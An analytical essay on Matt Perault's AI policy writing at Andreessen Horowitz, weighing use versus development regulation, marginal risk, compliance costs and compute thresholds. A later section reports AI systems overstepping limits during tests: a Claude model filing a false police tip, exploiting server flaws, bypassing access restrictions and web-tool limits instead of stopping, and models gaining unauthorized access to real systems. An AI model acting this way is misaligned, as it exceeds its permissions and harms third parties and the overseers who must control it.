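# Matt Perault's AI policy writing at Andreessen Horowitz, 2024 to 2025

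## Who Matt Perault is, whom he writes for and what he published

Matt Perault is an American technology-policy specialist who became head of AI policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) in November 2024. Over the following year he wrote a series of posts for the firm about how the United States should regulate artificial intelligence. In them he argues that the law should govern what people do with AI rather than how developers build it, and that if AI models do need rules of their own, Congress should write them rather than the states. He also argues that heavy compliance duties favour large companies because startups cannot afford the lawyers.

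Perault led global policy planning on competition, law enforcement and human rights at Facebook, the kind of large company he now warns about. a16z gives his title there as head of global policy development, while the National Security Institute at George Mason University, where he is a fellow, gives it as a director of public policy. Later, at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, he ran the Center on Technology Policy and taught in the School of Information and Library Science. He also consulted for Open Water Strategies. He has degrees in law from Harvard, public policy from Duke and political science from Brown. The cryptocurrency news site ChainCatcher relayed the news of his hiring on 15 November 2024 in *a16z appoints former Facebook policy director Matt Perault as head of AI policy* (2024). He was to work with both political parties on open-source models and AI startups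 for the firm's Washington office.

He has used a few terms throughout his writing since then. Little Tech is a16z's name for startups and small developers, as opposed to large technology companies. A base model is a general-purpose AI model that a developer trains from scratch and that others may adapt, for example by training it further on legal documents. Development regulation governs how a model is designed, trained, tested or released, regardless of how anyone later uses it. One example is a duty to audit a model before release. Use regulation governs conduct. For example, civil rights law bars a landlord from turning tenants away because of their race, whether a clerk or software screens them. Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. If Congress set rules for testing models and barred the states from adding their own, a state's testing law would lose its force.

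### What the firm had already argued

A venture capital firm raises money from outside investors, buys stakes in young companies and profits if a few of them become very valuable. The technology blog Techdirt describes a16z as an investor in OpenAI, so the firm's AI holdings are not all small companies. a16z says Perault oversees its AI policy strategy and helps its portfolio companies navigate AI policy.

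On 5 July 2024, four months before Perault joined the firm, its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, set out its policy position in *The Little Tech Agenda*. They called bad government policy the greatest threat to startups. They argued that dominant companies, which all began as startups, seek regulatory capture once they have won their markets, meaning laws and regulations that protect their position and that newcomers cannot meet. Competition then dies, they said, and the economy stagnates. As a sign of stagnation they cited productivity growth, which they said is lower than before the 1970s. This is weak evidence for regulatory capture in particular, since economists have proposed many causes for the slowdown.

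In the essay, Andreessen and Horowitz also promise to support politicians who are friendly to Little Tech and oppose those who are hostile to it, regardless of their party or other beliefs. They put "all of our resources" behind the effort.

The main fight that summer was over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models. Its final version covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and expensive adaptations of them. The Pluribus News article *Lawmakers are warned that AI regulation could stifle innovation* calls a16z a key force in the opposition. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

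A year later Collin McCune, the firm's head of government affairs, restated its objections in *The Precautionary Empire* (2025). He writes that SB 1047 would have banned open source (publishing a model so that anyone can run and change it), demanded nearly impossible audits and imposed sweeping liability, and that some versions would have hit research labs and hobbyists as hard as giants. Parts of this go too far. The bill contained no ban on open source. Its opponents inferred one from the liability a developer might face for what strangers did with a published model, which is a serious but separate objection. Few hobbyists would have met the bill's threshold of $100 million in training costs, though McCune refers only to "some versions", and the text did change as it moved through the legislature. Perault joined a16z after the veto and had no part in its campaign against the bill, but he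 took up the campaign's central worry that a law aimed at a handful of giants would also catch small developers.

### From a talk in New Orleans to a roadmap for Congress

Perault's earliest reported statement in the job was a talk to state officials in New Orleans in late 2024, at the Council of State Governments' national conference. Pluribus News said he made "the most strident case against comprehensive regulation" of the speakers there. He told the officials to find out how existing law applies to AI before filling gaps, to weigh costs against benefits, and not to put "an enormous regulatory burden on the development of models". He suggested model legislation from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group, as a possible guide. He also criticized Colorado's new AI law, saying that the risk assessments it requires hold startups back from entering the market.

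Perault argues for waiting for evidence before regulating. Monique Priestley, a Vermont state representative who was in the room and was preparing a bill on the Colorado model, objected to the harm that could occur during the wait, an objection that has recurred since. She told Pluribus News that industry always wants to see demonstrated harm before anyone regulates, "but we did that with social media, we did that with data privacy."

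The New Orleans talk, as reported, already holds the appeal to existing law and the worry about startups. The constitutional argument came with the posts. Colleagues share the byline on some of them, among them McCune and Jai Ramaswamy, whom a16z lists as chief legal and policy officer. The main pieces are these:

- 27 January 2025: Perault's *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* gives the basic case for use regulation.
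- 4 February 2025: Perault's *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*, a response to the release of a strong model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, divides the work of regulation between Congress and the states.
- 14 March 2025: Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault's *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* presents the advice that the firm had sent to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy that week.
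- 17 March 2025: Perault's *A Policy Blueprint for US Investment in AI Talent and Infrastructure* asks for public spending, including a National AI Competitiveness Institute to lower barriers for small developers.
- 2025 (undated): Perault's *AI Model Facts* proposes a short mandatory fact sheet for base models in place of longer disclosure rules.
- 28 May 2025: *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, by Perault and the a16z investor Guido Appenzeller, would have laws pick out large developers by their revenue, and not by the cost of training a model or the computing power it took.
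- 2 September 2025: *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* deals with the constitutional limits on state AI laws. The firm put it on the reading list for a16z's *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, a podcast episode released six days later.
- 17 December 2025: a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* gathers the earlier proposals into nine "pillars" for Congress.
- 14 April 2026: Ramaswamy and Perault's *The Evidence Gap* argues that judges lack the data to weigh the costs and benefits of state AI laws.

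The firm also runs a newsletter and podcast, the *a16z AI Policy Brief*, in which Perault usually asks the questions. The episode list shows the subject narrowing towards the end of 2025, when Congress was debating preemption. *Who Regulates AI* came out on 20 November, and a panel of appellate lawyers discussed preemption in an episode on 24 November. On 3 December, Perault and Appenzeller returned to their proposal on revenue in *What Counts as an AI Startup*. An episode on 12 December was about lessons from the Telecommunications Act of 1996. In January 2026, Perault and Ramaswamy discussed regulating the use of AI with Martin Casado, a general partner who invests in AI infrastructure and has written on AI policy under his own name. The newsletter also carried *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, which sets out ten principles on who should pay when AI causes harm.

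a16z prints a notice beneath the signed posts on its website saying that the views are those of the individuals and not of the firm. The Roadmap, however, is written as "we" at a16z, and Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault presented it together on the podcast, so its positions are the firm's. In practice these differ little from Perault's own, because the Roadmap adopts the use-not-development principle, the competitiveness institute and the fact sheet from posts he had signed alone.

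The Roadmap got some extra notice because it came out a week after President Trump signed an executive order pressing states to drop their own AI laws. In *Child Protection, National Security Lead Proposed AI Laws from Andreesen Horowitz*, The Daily Upside found it notable that the firm did not ask for exclusive federal control and wanted states to keep enforcing their own laws against harmful uses.

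These pieces never set a size limit for Little Tech. In *AI Model Facts*, Perault describes companies that may not have a general counsel. According to the a16z episode notes, the December conversation with Appenzeller discusses when startups reach $100 million in training spending, and a company with that budget can hire a lawyer. The term covers both kinds of company, but an argument that is persuasive for a team of five may be much less so for a well-funded laboratory.

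### The firm's interest

a16z gains when its AI companies grow, and rules that make models more expensive to build work against that. The firm considers this kind of motive fair game when it writes about its opponents. McCune says that many advocacy groups calling for AI rules take money from large philanthropic networks and from established corporations that profit from weaker competition. He borrows the phrase "baptists and bootleggers" for the alliance: idealists who believe they are protecting the public, working beside opportunists who are protecting market share. By that standard a16z's own money is relevant too.

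The fullest attack on it is Tyler Johnston's *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (2026), written for the Midas Project, an advocacy group. Johnston surveys 18 of the firm's investments, including gambling platforms, AI companion apps that he links to suicide, and a site hosting thousands of deepfake models, 96% of them aimed at identifiable women. He also writes that the firm helped launch a $100 million super PAC (a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), that former partners took government posts, and that the firm pushed successfully for the executive order against state AI laws. He concludes that the light regulation the firm wants would protect its returns. The firm did not answer his request for comment.

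Johnston's most detailed case is Doublespeed, which received $1 million from a16z's Speedrun programme in October 2025. The company uses thousands of real phones to run fake social media accounts, so that AI-generated advertisements pass for posts by ordinary people. Its founder, Zuhair Lakhani, said his earlier supplement marketing "should definitely be like kind of illegal". Johnston acknowledges that such deception may not break any law, but warns that if a16z prevails, "we might never update the rulebook".

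That reading of Perault's position is too strong. Perault accepts new laws that address a risk supported by evidence and do more good than harm, and the Roadmap says Congress may need to fill gaps. Johnston also makes clear that he picked the 18 companies for their notoriety, so they are weak evidence about the portfolio as a whole. Most of his examples are products and services, and regulating the use of AI is supposed to cover harmful products. If prosecutors enforced the law as vigorously as Perault asks, some of a16z's own companies would be defendants.

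Mike Masnick, who writes for Techdirt, doubts that the firm speaks for small companies at all. His *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) notes that Andreessen has sat for years on the board of Meta, Facebook's parent, which he calls "the most anti-little tech company around". In 2024 Andreessen and Horowitz gave the Biden administration's approach to AI as one reason for supporting Trump. By June 2026 the Trump administration had made Anthropic switch off two models and OpenAI limit the release of another. Masnick heard no protest from either founder, and infers that they had wanted access to power all along.

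Andreessen's seat on Meta's board plainly conflicts with a16z's "Little Tech" slogan. Readers should know about it, though it doesn't show that he steers the firm's policy towards Meta's wishes. The two founders' silence is weaker evidence, because their policy staff were still discussing the subject. The a16z episode list for April 2026 has Perault and McCune discussing licensing regimes and the danger of regulatory capture.

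The Roadmap comes closest to a reply, although it was published before both critiques. In it, a16z says its funds last 10 to 20 years, so it needs trustworthy products and markets that stay healthy until the funds close. It says a boom built on unsafe or misleading AI would hurt its founders, its investors and the firm itself. The liability guide makes the same point and adds that a market collapse caused by public backlash reduces the value of firms like a16z.

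This argument is partly right, because a fund that must hold shares for a decade has more reason to fear a scandal than a trader does. But it covers only harms that hurt the company before the fund sells its stake. It is weakest when the injured person is not a customer, such as a woman depicted in a deepfake or someone deceived by a fake account, because that person cannot punish the company by giving up its product. A venture fund can also absorb many failures if one investment succeeds hugely, so its long life does not make it careful about each company.

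In its liability guide, a16z proposes holding people accountable for harmful uses of AI, but presuming that the user, not the developer, is liable for what a model produces on request. The firm asks lawmakers to consider capping statutory damages and setting a deadline after a product's release beyond which nobody could sue. It also suggests that public enforcers, instead of private plaintiffs, might bring cases over how developers build AI. The firm defends these limits as protection for startups that one weak lawsuit could ruin, and some of them have precedents in vaccine and aviation law. They would also reduce what a16z's companies pay when something goes wrong. The firm promises that existing law will deal with harmful uses, but that law would help injured people less if a16z's proposals made it harder to use against developers.

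## The argument from history and existing law: regulate use, not development

The idea "regulate use, not development" unites Perault's posts. In September 2025 he said on the a16z podcast that the firm had adopted it before he arrived, and that he wished he could take credit for it. His January 2025 post argued for it from history and existing law.

### The case as Perault made it

No single law governs how companies build computers, Perault writes, but anyone who commits a crime with one is liable for the crime. He makes a similar argument about the internet's protocols, the shared technical rules by which machines exchange data (TCP/IP), web pages (HTTP) and email (SMTP). In his account, Congress contributed to the internet boom with the Scientific and Advanced Technology Act of 1992 and put no duties on the protocols, and the rules applied instead to the browsers and websites that people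 used. He also uses the example of a hammer. Someone who hurts another person with one is held responsible, and lawmakers have no separate regime for how hammers are made.

Fraud, civil rights, antitrust and consumer protection statutes already cover AI because they forbid conduct whatever tool a person uses. Perault argues that a rule about models adds nothing to them. In his view, a criminal who steals with AI would be no more liable than before, but a startup would have to work through requirements that depend on the mathematics its engineers chose. He would instead strengthen enforcement through technical training for prosecutors and better information sharing between agencies. He wants any new law to address "evidence-based risk", a term he doesn't define, though he says the law's benefits must exceed its costs, including lost competition.

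He added an economic point in June 2025 on *The Case for Smarter AI Regulation, With Matt Perault*, a podcast from the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF). He said a requirement on development works like a tax on both useful and harmful AI. He guessed that more than 80% of AI proposals regulate development, though he admitted he hadn't counted.

### One fraud under two kinds of law

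Suppose a man takes a teenager's voice from an online video, imitates it with AI software, phones her grandmother and asks for $5,000 in bail money. Under use regulation, a prosecutor charges him with fraud. Using AI doesn't change the charge, although investigators may need training to prove that the voice was synthetic. If the company behind the software advertised it for impersonating people, a state attorney general could also take action against the company. A firm that makes voice software for audiobooks has no new legal obligations.

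Regulating development would start earlier, with whoever built the voice model. A law might require developers to assess the risk of impersonation before release, or to build in a check that the voice's owner has agreed to the copy. The audiobook firm would also have to comply. The man on the phone might switch to a model published openly or released abroad, and if the police caught him, he would be as guilty as under the old law.

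But holding a scammer liable may not protect his victim. The police may never find the man who called the grandmother, and a conviction may not bring her money back. A consent check that stopped some of these calls would protect people without changing fraud law. Perault's post shows that model rules don't change who is liable, but it has no evidence on how many scammers a check would stop or how much it would burden honest developers. He was more careful on the ITIF podcast, where he granted that development rules might conceivably reduce harm but objected that they would reduce good development too.

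The boundary between use and development is also unclear when someone builds a tool for crime. In *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, an a16z podcast episode from January 2026, Perault raised a hypothetical "Fraud GPT", and Martin Casado replied that even this would count as use. A few minutes earlier, Jai Ramaswamy, a former prosecutor, had said that writing malicious software isn't a crime in itself, because security testers write the same code; the crime is sending it to break into other people's computers. Casado's view would let regulators act directly against the builder of Fraud GPT, while Ramaswamy's might protect the builder until somebody used it.

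### Hammers and computers, drugs and aircraft

Perault's examples suit his purpose, but some are weaker than they look. Congress wrote the 1992 act mainly to support technician training at community colleges, with a provision on the National Science Foundation's computer networks, so it is poor evidence that lawmakers considered regulating protocols and decided against it. Computers do face design rules. The Federal Communications Commission limits the radio interference they may emit, and manufacturers have to show that they comply before selling them.

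Other products face much more regulation. A drug company must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies the design of an airliner before it carries passengers. Carmakers don't need approval for each model, but they must certify that it meets federal safety standards. In the January 2026 episode, Perault asked Casado why governments shouldn't regulate AI the way they regulate cars and airlines. Casado answered that regulators already add rules according to where a computer is used, so a computer in an aircraft has to meet aviation rules. For software in general, he said, decades of policy already exist, and lawmakers should depart from it only when they understand what has changed.

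Rob Atkinson, the host of the ITIF podcast, offered a different answer. He said car regulators specify how strong a joint must be, not which kind of welding a manufacturer must use. Perault agreed. This is a good argument against micromanaging engineers, but neither man acknowledged that it leaves room for regulating development. A rule about the strength of a joint binds the manufacturer before anyone has driven the car. A law that required a model to resist requests for help with a biological weapon, but let the developer decide how to train it, would likewise regulate development.

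Hammers and drugs differ mostly in whether users can see the danger and whether harm requires misuse. Anyone can tell what a hammer will do, and it rarely injures a stranger unless somebody swings it. A patient can't tell a safe pill from a dangerous one, and a bad drug injures people even if everyone who made, prescribed and took it meant well. Punishing misuse doesn't prevent those injuries, because they happen when the drug is used as intended.

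AI has features of both tools and drugs. A general-purpose model has as many uses as a computer, which makes it harder to approve than a drug that a regulator can test against one disease. But developers can't predict a model's behaviour from its design alone and have to test it, much as drug companies do. The better analogy therefore depends on the harm. Perault's hammer analogy fits the fraudulent phone call fairly well, since a person with bad intent uses the software to harm the victim. It fits worse when a model takes many steps on its own, or when the damage would be so large that no later punishment or payment could make up for it.

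### Marginal risk

a16z's test for when new law is justified came from Casado, not Perault. Casado (2024), in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, an essay that first appeared in Fortune, argued that lawmakers should leave the existing rules alone until they understand the marginal risk of AI relative to existing computer systems.

Suppose a gang can write 200 convincing scam emails a day by hand and 20,000 with a language model. The marginal risk is the additional fraud that results from the extra 19,800 emails, after allowing for spam filters, banks' fraud checks and limits on how much money the gang can collect. A law justified by the total amount of email fraud would target a problem that AI mostly didn't cause.

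Casado's definition of marginal risk is stricter than this example suggests. He means "a new class of risk" that calls for a "paradigmatic shift in policy". His model is the early internet, where worms spread through networks in a way no earlier threat had, and countries that relied more on computers became more vulnerable than their rivals. Under that definition, the 20,000 emails might not count, because email fraud is an old kind of crime. When Perault credited Casado's essay on the September 2025 podcast, he described marginal risk as "incremental additional risk", which would include the emails. The difference matters because most of what AI has done for criminals so far is to make old crimes easier to commit.

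Casado cited GPT-2, an OpenAI model that many people had called too dangerous to release, as evidence that fears about AI go beyond the facts. He also cited deepfakes, which he said had no meaningful effect on the 2024 presidential election. These are fair examples of failed predictions, but they provide little evidence about more capable models built two years after the ones he was writing about.

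The term "marginal risk" spread through a16z's work over the following year. Perault didn't use it in his January post, but in June 2025 he told ITIF that lawmakers should consider new rules for marginal risk if existing law proved insufficient. In December 2025 the Roadmap made it the standard for any new federal law on AI harms.

### Who gathers the evidence?

The difficulty is that somebody has to measure the risk, and the companies best placed to do so may prefer not to. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes Casado's essay among several calls to wait for better evidence, and argues that waiting can prevent the evidence from appearing. Its example is Bing Chat, which Microsoft released in February 2023 and which sometimes threatened users. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so outside researchers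 couldn't learn from it. The paper also notes that lawyers commonly advise companies against putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer may later read the document to a jury.

Casper and colleagues' solution is to separate substantive regulation from process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for instance by forbidding a release. Process regulation governs how they do it, for instance by requiring them to register a large model, assess its risks, report serious incidents or protect whistleblowers. Casper and colleagues concede that scientific uncertainty can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because those rules produce the missing information.

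This is the best objection to the marginal-risk test, and it doesn't depend on any forecast of catastrophe. It is weakest on compliance costs. Its proponents call the risk of unneeded paperwork "practically negligible" and point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already committed to the most demanding practices on their list, but those are the companies Perault worries about least. They also draw a comparison with the tobacco industry, which asked for more research too. That is a reason for suspicion, but a self-interested request for evidence can still be correct.

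a16z has responded to the broader charge that it would act only after people are hurt. On the September 2025 podcast Perault said that this "is how our legal system is designed". He asked his host to imagine the government collecting information about him, predicting that he might commit a crime and stepping in beforehand. People find that frightening, he said, and the predictions often fail. The comparison doesn't work well. A person has a right not to be treated as a suspect, whereas nobody thinks a crash test violates the rights of a car. American law also intervenes before harm all the time, as any drug company could tell him. His better argument was the practical one, that the proposed checks might cost startups a lot and still miss the harm. In the same conversation he allowed that existing law is "probably not where we end".

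The January 2026 episode covered social media, the example Vermont legislator Monique Priestley had used against waiting. Casado said that social media was a use of the internet, and that hardly anyone thinks its harms were a reason not to build the internet. Ramaswamy added that nobody in 1998 could have written sensible rules for services that didn't exist yet. He recalled that law enforcement had once fought encryption, which online shopping turned out to need. These are reasonable replies to someone who wants to stop research or lock in detailed rules early, but they don't address process regulation. A duty to report incidents would not have stopped anyone from building a social network, and lawmakers might have learned about the harms sooner.

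Casado also said in that episode that Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, regards marginal risk as an open research question. Casado saw this as a reason to hold off on development rules, whereas Casper and colleagues would see it as a reason to make developers disclose what they know.

### What the Roadmap added

By December 2025 a16z had moved partway towards its critics' position. The first part of the Roadmap turns Perault's January argument into recommendations for Congress. a16z wants a federal law to state that criminal, civil rights, consumer protection and antitrust law apply to cases involving AI. The Justice Department and other enforcers would examine how those laws work in practice and report any gaps, and agencies would get the money, staff and expertise to bring cases. Defendants could still cite good-faith safeguards, which would be judged by what is normal for a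 company of their size. The later parts cover a short disclosure list for models, the division of power between Congress and the states, and public spending on training, infrastructure, research and government services.

The proposals on minors are more of a departure. Children under 13 would need a parent's consent to use AI services. For users aged 13 to 17, providers would have to give parents control over privacy, content and hours of use. Providers would also have to tell young users that they are talking to an AI, not a person or a licensed therapist, and have procedures for users who mention suicide, including referral to prevention services. a16z opposes any general ban on teenagers using AI.

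All of these duties apply before anyone is hurt, and they shape how companies design their products. Perault can still say that they fit his January post, in which he accepted rules for applications and opposed them for the underlying technology. But they conflict with the suggestion that punishing bad actors under existing law is nearly enough. They also leave a large gap, because the protections for teenagers apply only "when providers know users are minors", which gives providers a reason not to find out.

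On national security, a16z suggests that a federal technical office might test models for their usefulness in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and for "the ability to evade human control". Casper and colleagues asked for something similar, putting government institutes that evaluate AI systems first on their list of 15 goals. Britain already has one, the AI Security Institute, which found in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that an Anthropic model announced in April 2026 was significantly better than its predecessors at simulated cyberattacks with many steps. a16z doesn't specify whether American developers would have to submit their models for testing, or what would happen if a model did badly, so the office could find a danger and be unable to do anything about it.

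In the same part of the Roadmap, a16z also assumes an answer that one of the measurements, a test of marginal risk, is supposed to provide. It writes that AI could let people with little technical skill attack critical infrastructure, but claims that AI creates no "net-new incremental risk" because it helps defenders as much as attackers.

### Two tests from 2026

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and compared Claude Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of the benchmarks measure exploit development, which means turning a known software flaw into a working attack.

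The model's ability to find flaws was harder to judge. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 organizations rose to 262% above their 2025 baseline in May, after companies began using the model to check their software. But Anthropic had put up to $100 million in credits into that effort, so the rise might reflect spending more than skill. The maintainers of curl, whose code is heavily audited, got one minor vulnerability and four false alarms from the model. Epoch AI concluded that the jump in exploit development was real but that the gain in finding flaws was unclear.

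This is the kind of careful work Casado asked for, and it took about two months. It partly supports him, because a law based on the raw count of vulnerabilities would have relied on a misleading number. But it also casts doubt on the Roadmap's claim that attackers and defenders benefit equally. Epoch AI expects that if such capabilities became widely available, companies would have to patch software much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks. Many organizations patch slowly. The review also compares a new model with earlier models, whereas Casado's baseline was existing computer systems. If analysts compare each new model only with the one before it, each step can look modest while the total grows large.

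Anthropic's own tests raised a problem that Perault's January post didn't consider. On 18 July 2026 the company had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, make up example tasks on random web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police site, the model filled in a form saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October. They then found it in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

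Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government. Anthropic says that the real-world impact was minimal and that, in most cases, Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around the restriction instead of stopping.

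No user in the Philadelphia case meant to deceive the police. Laws against false reports generally require that somebody knew the report was false, so a prosecutor would have had nobody to charge. Negligence law might apply to Anthropic, which both developed and ran the model, but a claim for damages requires harm, and a tip in a spam folder caused very little. A use rule could still cover such cases if it made whoever runs an AI agent responsible for its actions regardless of intent. That works when the developer runs the agent. If an ordinary customer had been running the same model, the rule would have held that customer responsible for a false tip they hadn't asked for, from a model they couldn't retrain.

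The fixes all concerned development. Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, and it cut off live web access for internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). The public knows about the incidents because Anthropic decided to publish them, though it didn't name the organizations affected. Microsoft decided against disclosure in the case of Bing Chat.

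More serious cases had come to light in July. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that several models, including Mythos 5, had gained unauthorized access to real systems during pre-release cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic later altered the record of one test to make it clearer to the model that it was not in a simulation. Mythos 5 still attacked, though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. The company stressed that the models never strayed from their assigned exercises and in some cases tried to stop.

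In the January 2026 podcast, Casado said that development rules would be worth discussing if someone built a system that couldn't be contained, and that nobody had shown such a system. The July cases don't quite meet that condition, because the people running the tests had left the systems connected to the internet. But he also said that if a particular method of development proved damaging, "you'd say don't do that". Running attack exercises on a live internet connection is a good candidate for such a method. A rule that required developers to isolate those tests would regulate development, but it would be based on evidence and cost an audiobook startup nothing.

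Mythos also shows that there are places to intervene besides use and development. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, argues that the danger usually lies in particular capabilities and in who can access them. He is as wary of general oversight as Perault is, but thinks bank-style identity checks are worth considering for customers who want the most sensitive capabilities. Such checks could stop an attacker from using a model that a company runs on its own servers, without dictating how anyone builds AI. They would do nothing about a model that anyone can download, and they would not have kept Claude off the Philadelphia police site, because the customer in that case was Anthropic.

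## The argument from cost: size thresholds and disclosure rules

Perault's argument from cost depends on the assumption that complying with a rule on AI models costs roughly the same whatever the developer's size. Any developer has to read the law, gather the data, write the report and check it for mistakes that could bring a penalty. If this costs $500,000 a year, a startup with a budget of $5 million spends a tenth of it on compliance, while a company with a budget of $50 billion spends 0.001 percent. In February 2025 Perault wrote that a patchwork of state laws may burden large platforms but could "cripple Little Tech". In a16z's December 2025 episode on thresholds, Guido Appenzeller described a typical AI startup as perhaps seven people around a table, most with doctorates in computer science and none with a background in law.

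Compliance costs are only partly fixed, though. MIT Sloan cites surveys in which the cost of complying with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Europe's privacy law, ranged from $1.7 million for small and midsize firms to $70 million for larger ones. The larger firms paid about 40 times as much, but many of them are hundreds of times bigger, so the smaller firms still paid more per dollar of revenue, which is enough to support Perault's argument.

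### The figure from Europe

His main figure also comes from research on the GDPR. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, write that a study found small companies' profits fell by 12% after the law, compared with less than 5% for large ones. Their quotation from the study matches the abstract of a working paper, Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022), *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*. The working paper compares firms in industries that sell a lot to the European Union with firms in industries that sell little there, before and after enforcement began in 2018.

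The two percentages come from the paper, but they describe only technology firms. The estimates imply that profits fell by about 12.1% at technology firms with fewer than 500 employees and by about 4.6% at larger ones, though the second figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Across all industries, profits fell by about 8.5% at small firms and 7.9% at large ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank and a harsh critic of the GDPR, reported both comparisons. Perault and Ramaswamy reported only the one with the wider gap and did not mention that it was limited to technology firms.

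They also used an old draft. The journal version, Frey and Presidente (2024), *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, came out 18 months before their post, with a different sample and a different measure of exposure to Europe. It reports that profits fell by 2.1% at the technology firms most exposed to European consumers, an effect that was no longer statistically significant from 2019. (The two papers scale exposure differently, so 2.1% and 12% are not directly comparable.) The gap between small and large firms disappears when size is measured by sales, and is about two percentage points when it is measured by employees. Frey and Presidente still conclude that small companies bore the main burden, but they urge caution because their data contain too few small firms, and they do not necessarily interpret the link between the law and profits as causal.

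One of their results supports Perault's argument. The GDPR raised firms' one-off expenses and wage bills but not their ordinary operating costs, which is roughly the pattern a fixed compliance cost would produce. Johnson (2024), surveying the economics of the GDPR, also reports that it slowed the entry of new firms, sped up exits and reduced venture funding for technology companies. The direction of Perault's claim is therefore well supported, but its size is not.

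The GDPR is also an awkward precedent because it applies to almost any company that handles Europeans' personal data, whereas many proposed AI laws use thresholds to exempt small developers. Perault therefore has to show that these exemptions don't work, which he and Appenzeller tried to do in May 2025.

### Why compute cutoffs age

Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, criticize laws that set thresholds by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set its threshold at 10^26 operations, and the European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 for its strictest tier. As chips get faster, small companies will be able to reach thresholds that only the largest companies can reach today. As a cautionary example, the paper cites a 2023 proposal by the advocacy group Pause AI to require government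 approval for any model with more than a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Two years later, that rule would have covered most commercial models, and some open models had 670 billion parameters.

On the podcast, Appenzeller called any number in a statute "just a time bomb". He said that a leading AI chip performed about 4 trillion operations a second ten years ago and that Nvidia's H100 performs about 4 quadrillion, a thousandfold gain. At that speed one H100 would need about 800 years to reach 10^26 operations. After another thousandfold gain, a single chip would need less than ten months. On his own figures, then, the cutoff stops identifying large companies in about a decade. (He also said that chips had improved by a factor of 10 million since Intel's first processor. His numbers give 40 billion, so the slip understates his case.)

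How much this matters depends on what the cutoff is for. A compute cutoff will fail as a measure of a company's wealth, as Appenzeller says. But many lawmakers use compute as a rough measure of what a model can do, and a model doesn't become safer because it has become cheap to train. Appenzeller answers that once people can train such a model on a laptop, they will ignore the law or train it abroad. His point about enforcement in the 2030s is fair, but it is a weak reason to have no cutoff before then. The AI Act also lets regulators adjust its cutoff, though he and Perault doubt they could keep up.

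### What did the model cost?

A different problem with cutoffs based on training cost is that several companies may have paid for one model. Training usually starts with pre-training on huge amounts of text. Developers then fine-tune the model on selected examples and improve it further by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Nous Research, for instance, fine-tunes Llama models that Meta has pre-trained. If one developer spends $10 million fine-tuning a model that another spent $40 million pre-training, it is unclear whether the first developer's cost should count as $10 million or $50 million. Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on answers from a large "teacher" model, makes the accounting even harder because the teacher's owner has borne most of the cost.

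Appenzeller and Perault estimate the cost of developing DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama on reasoning traces (written-out working) from its own R1 model. They put the final training run at under $1,000, the research behind the traces at millions of dollars, and all the related research at Meta and DeepSeek at close to $1 billion.

The first figure can be checked. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one). Two of these compute the model's prediction, and four work out the corrections. The post gives 70 billion parameters and about a million traces. If a trace averages 2,000 tokens, the run takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^9), or 8.4 × 10^20 operations. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the numerical precision common in training (Appenzeller's higher figure is for lower-precision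 arithmetic), and perhaps 40% of that in practice. The run would need about 580 chip-hours. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a rental price of $2.49 an hour in April 2026, so the run would cost about $1,450.

DeepSeek's own account, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), suggests that "under $1,000" is probably several times too low. The company went through 800,000 samples two or three times, which would cost $2,300 to $3,500 at 2,000 tokens per sample. Traces can be much longer, and at an average of 8,000 tokens the cost would be $9,000 to $14,000, which a startup could still afford.

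The post also mislabels this run as the one that created R1 from DeepSeek's earlier V3 model. Creating R1 was a separate job, for which DeepSeek reports $294,000 of computing, including the creation of training data. V3 cost about $5.6 million to train, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). "Millions" is therefore right if the total includes V3, or if failed experiments and salaries add enough to the $294,000. The post does not break down the $1 billion, and nobody outside the two companies could.

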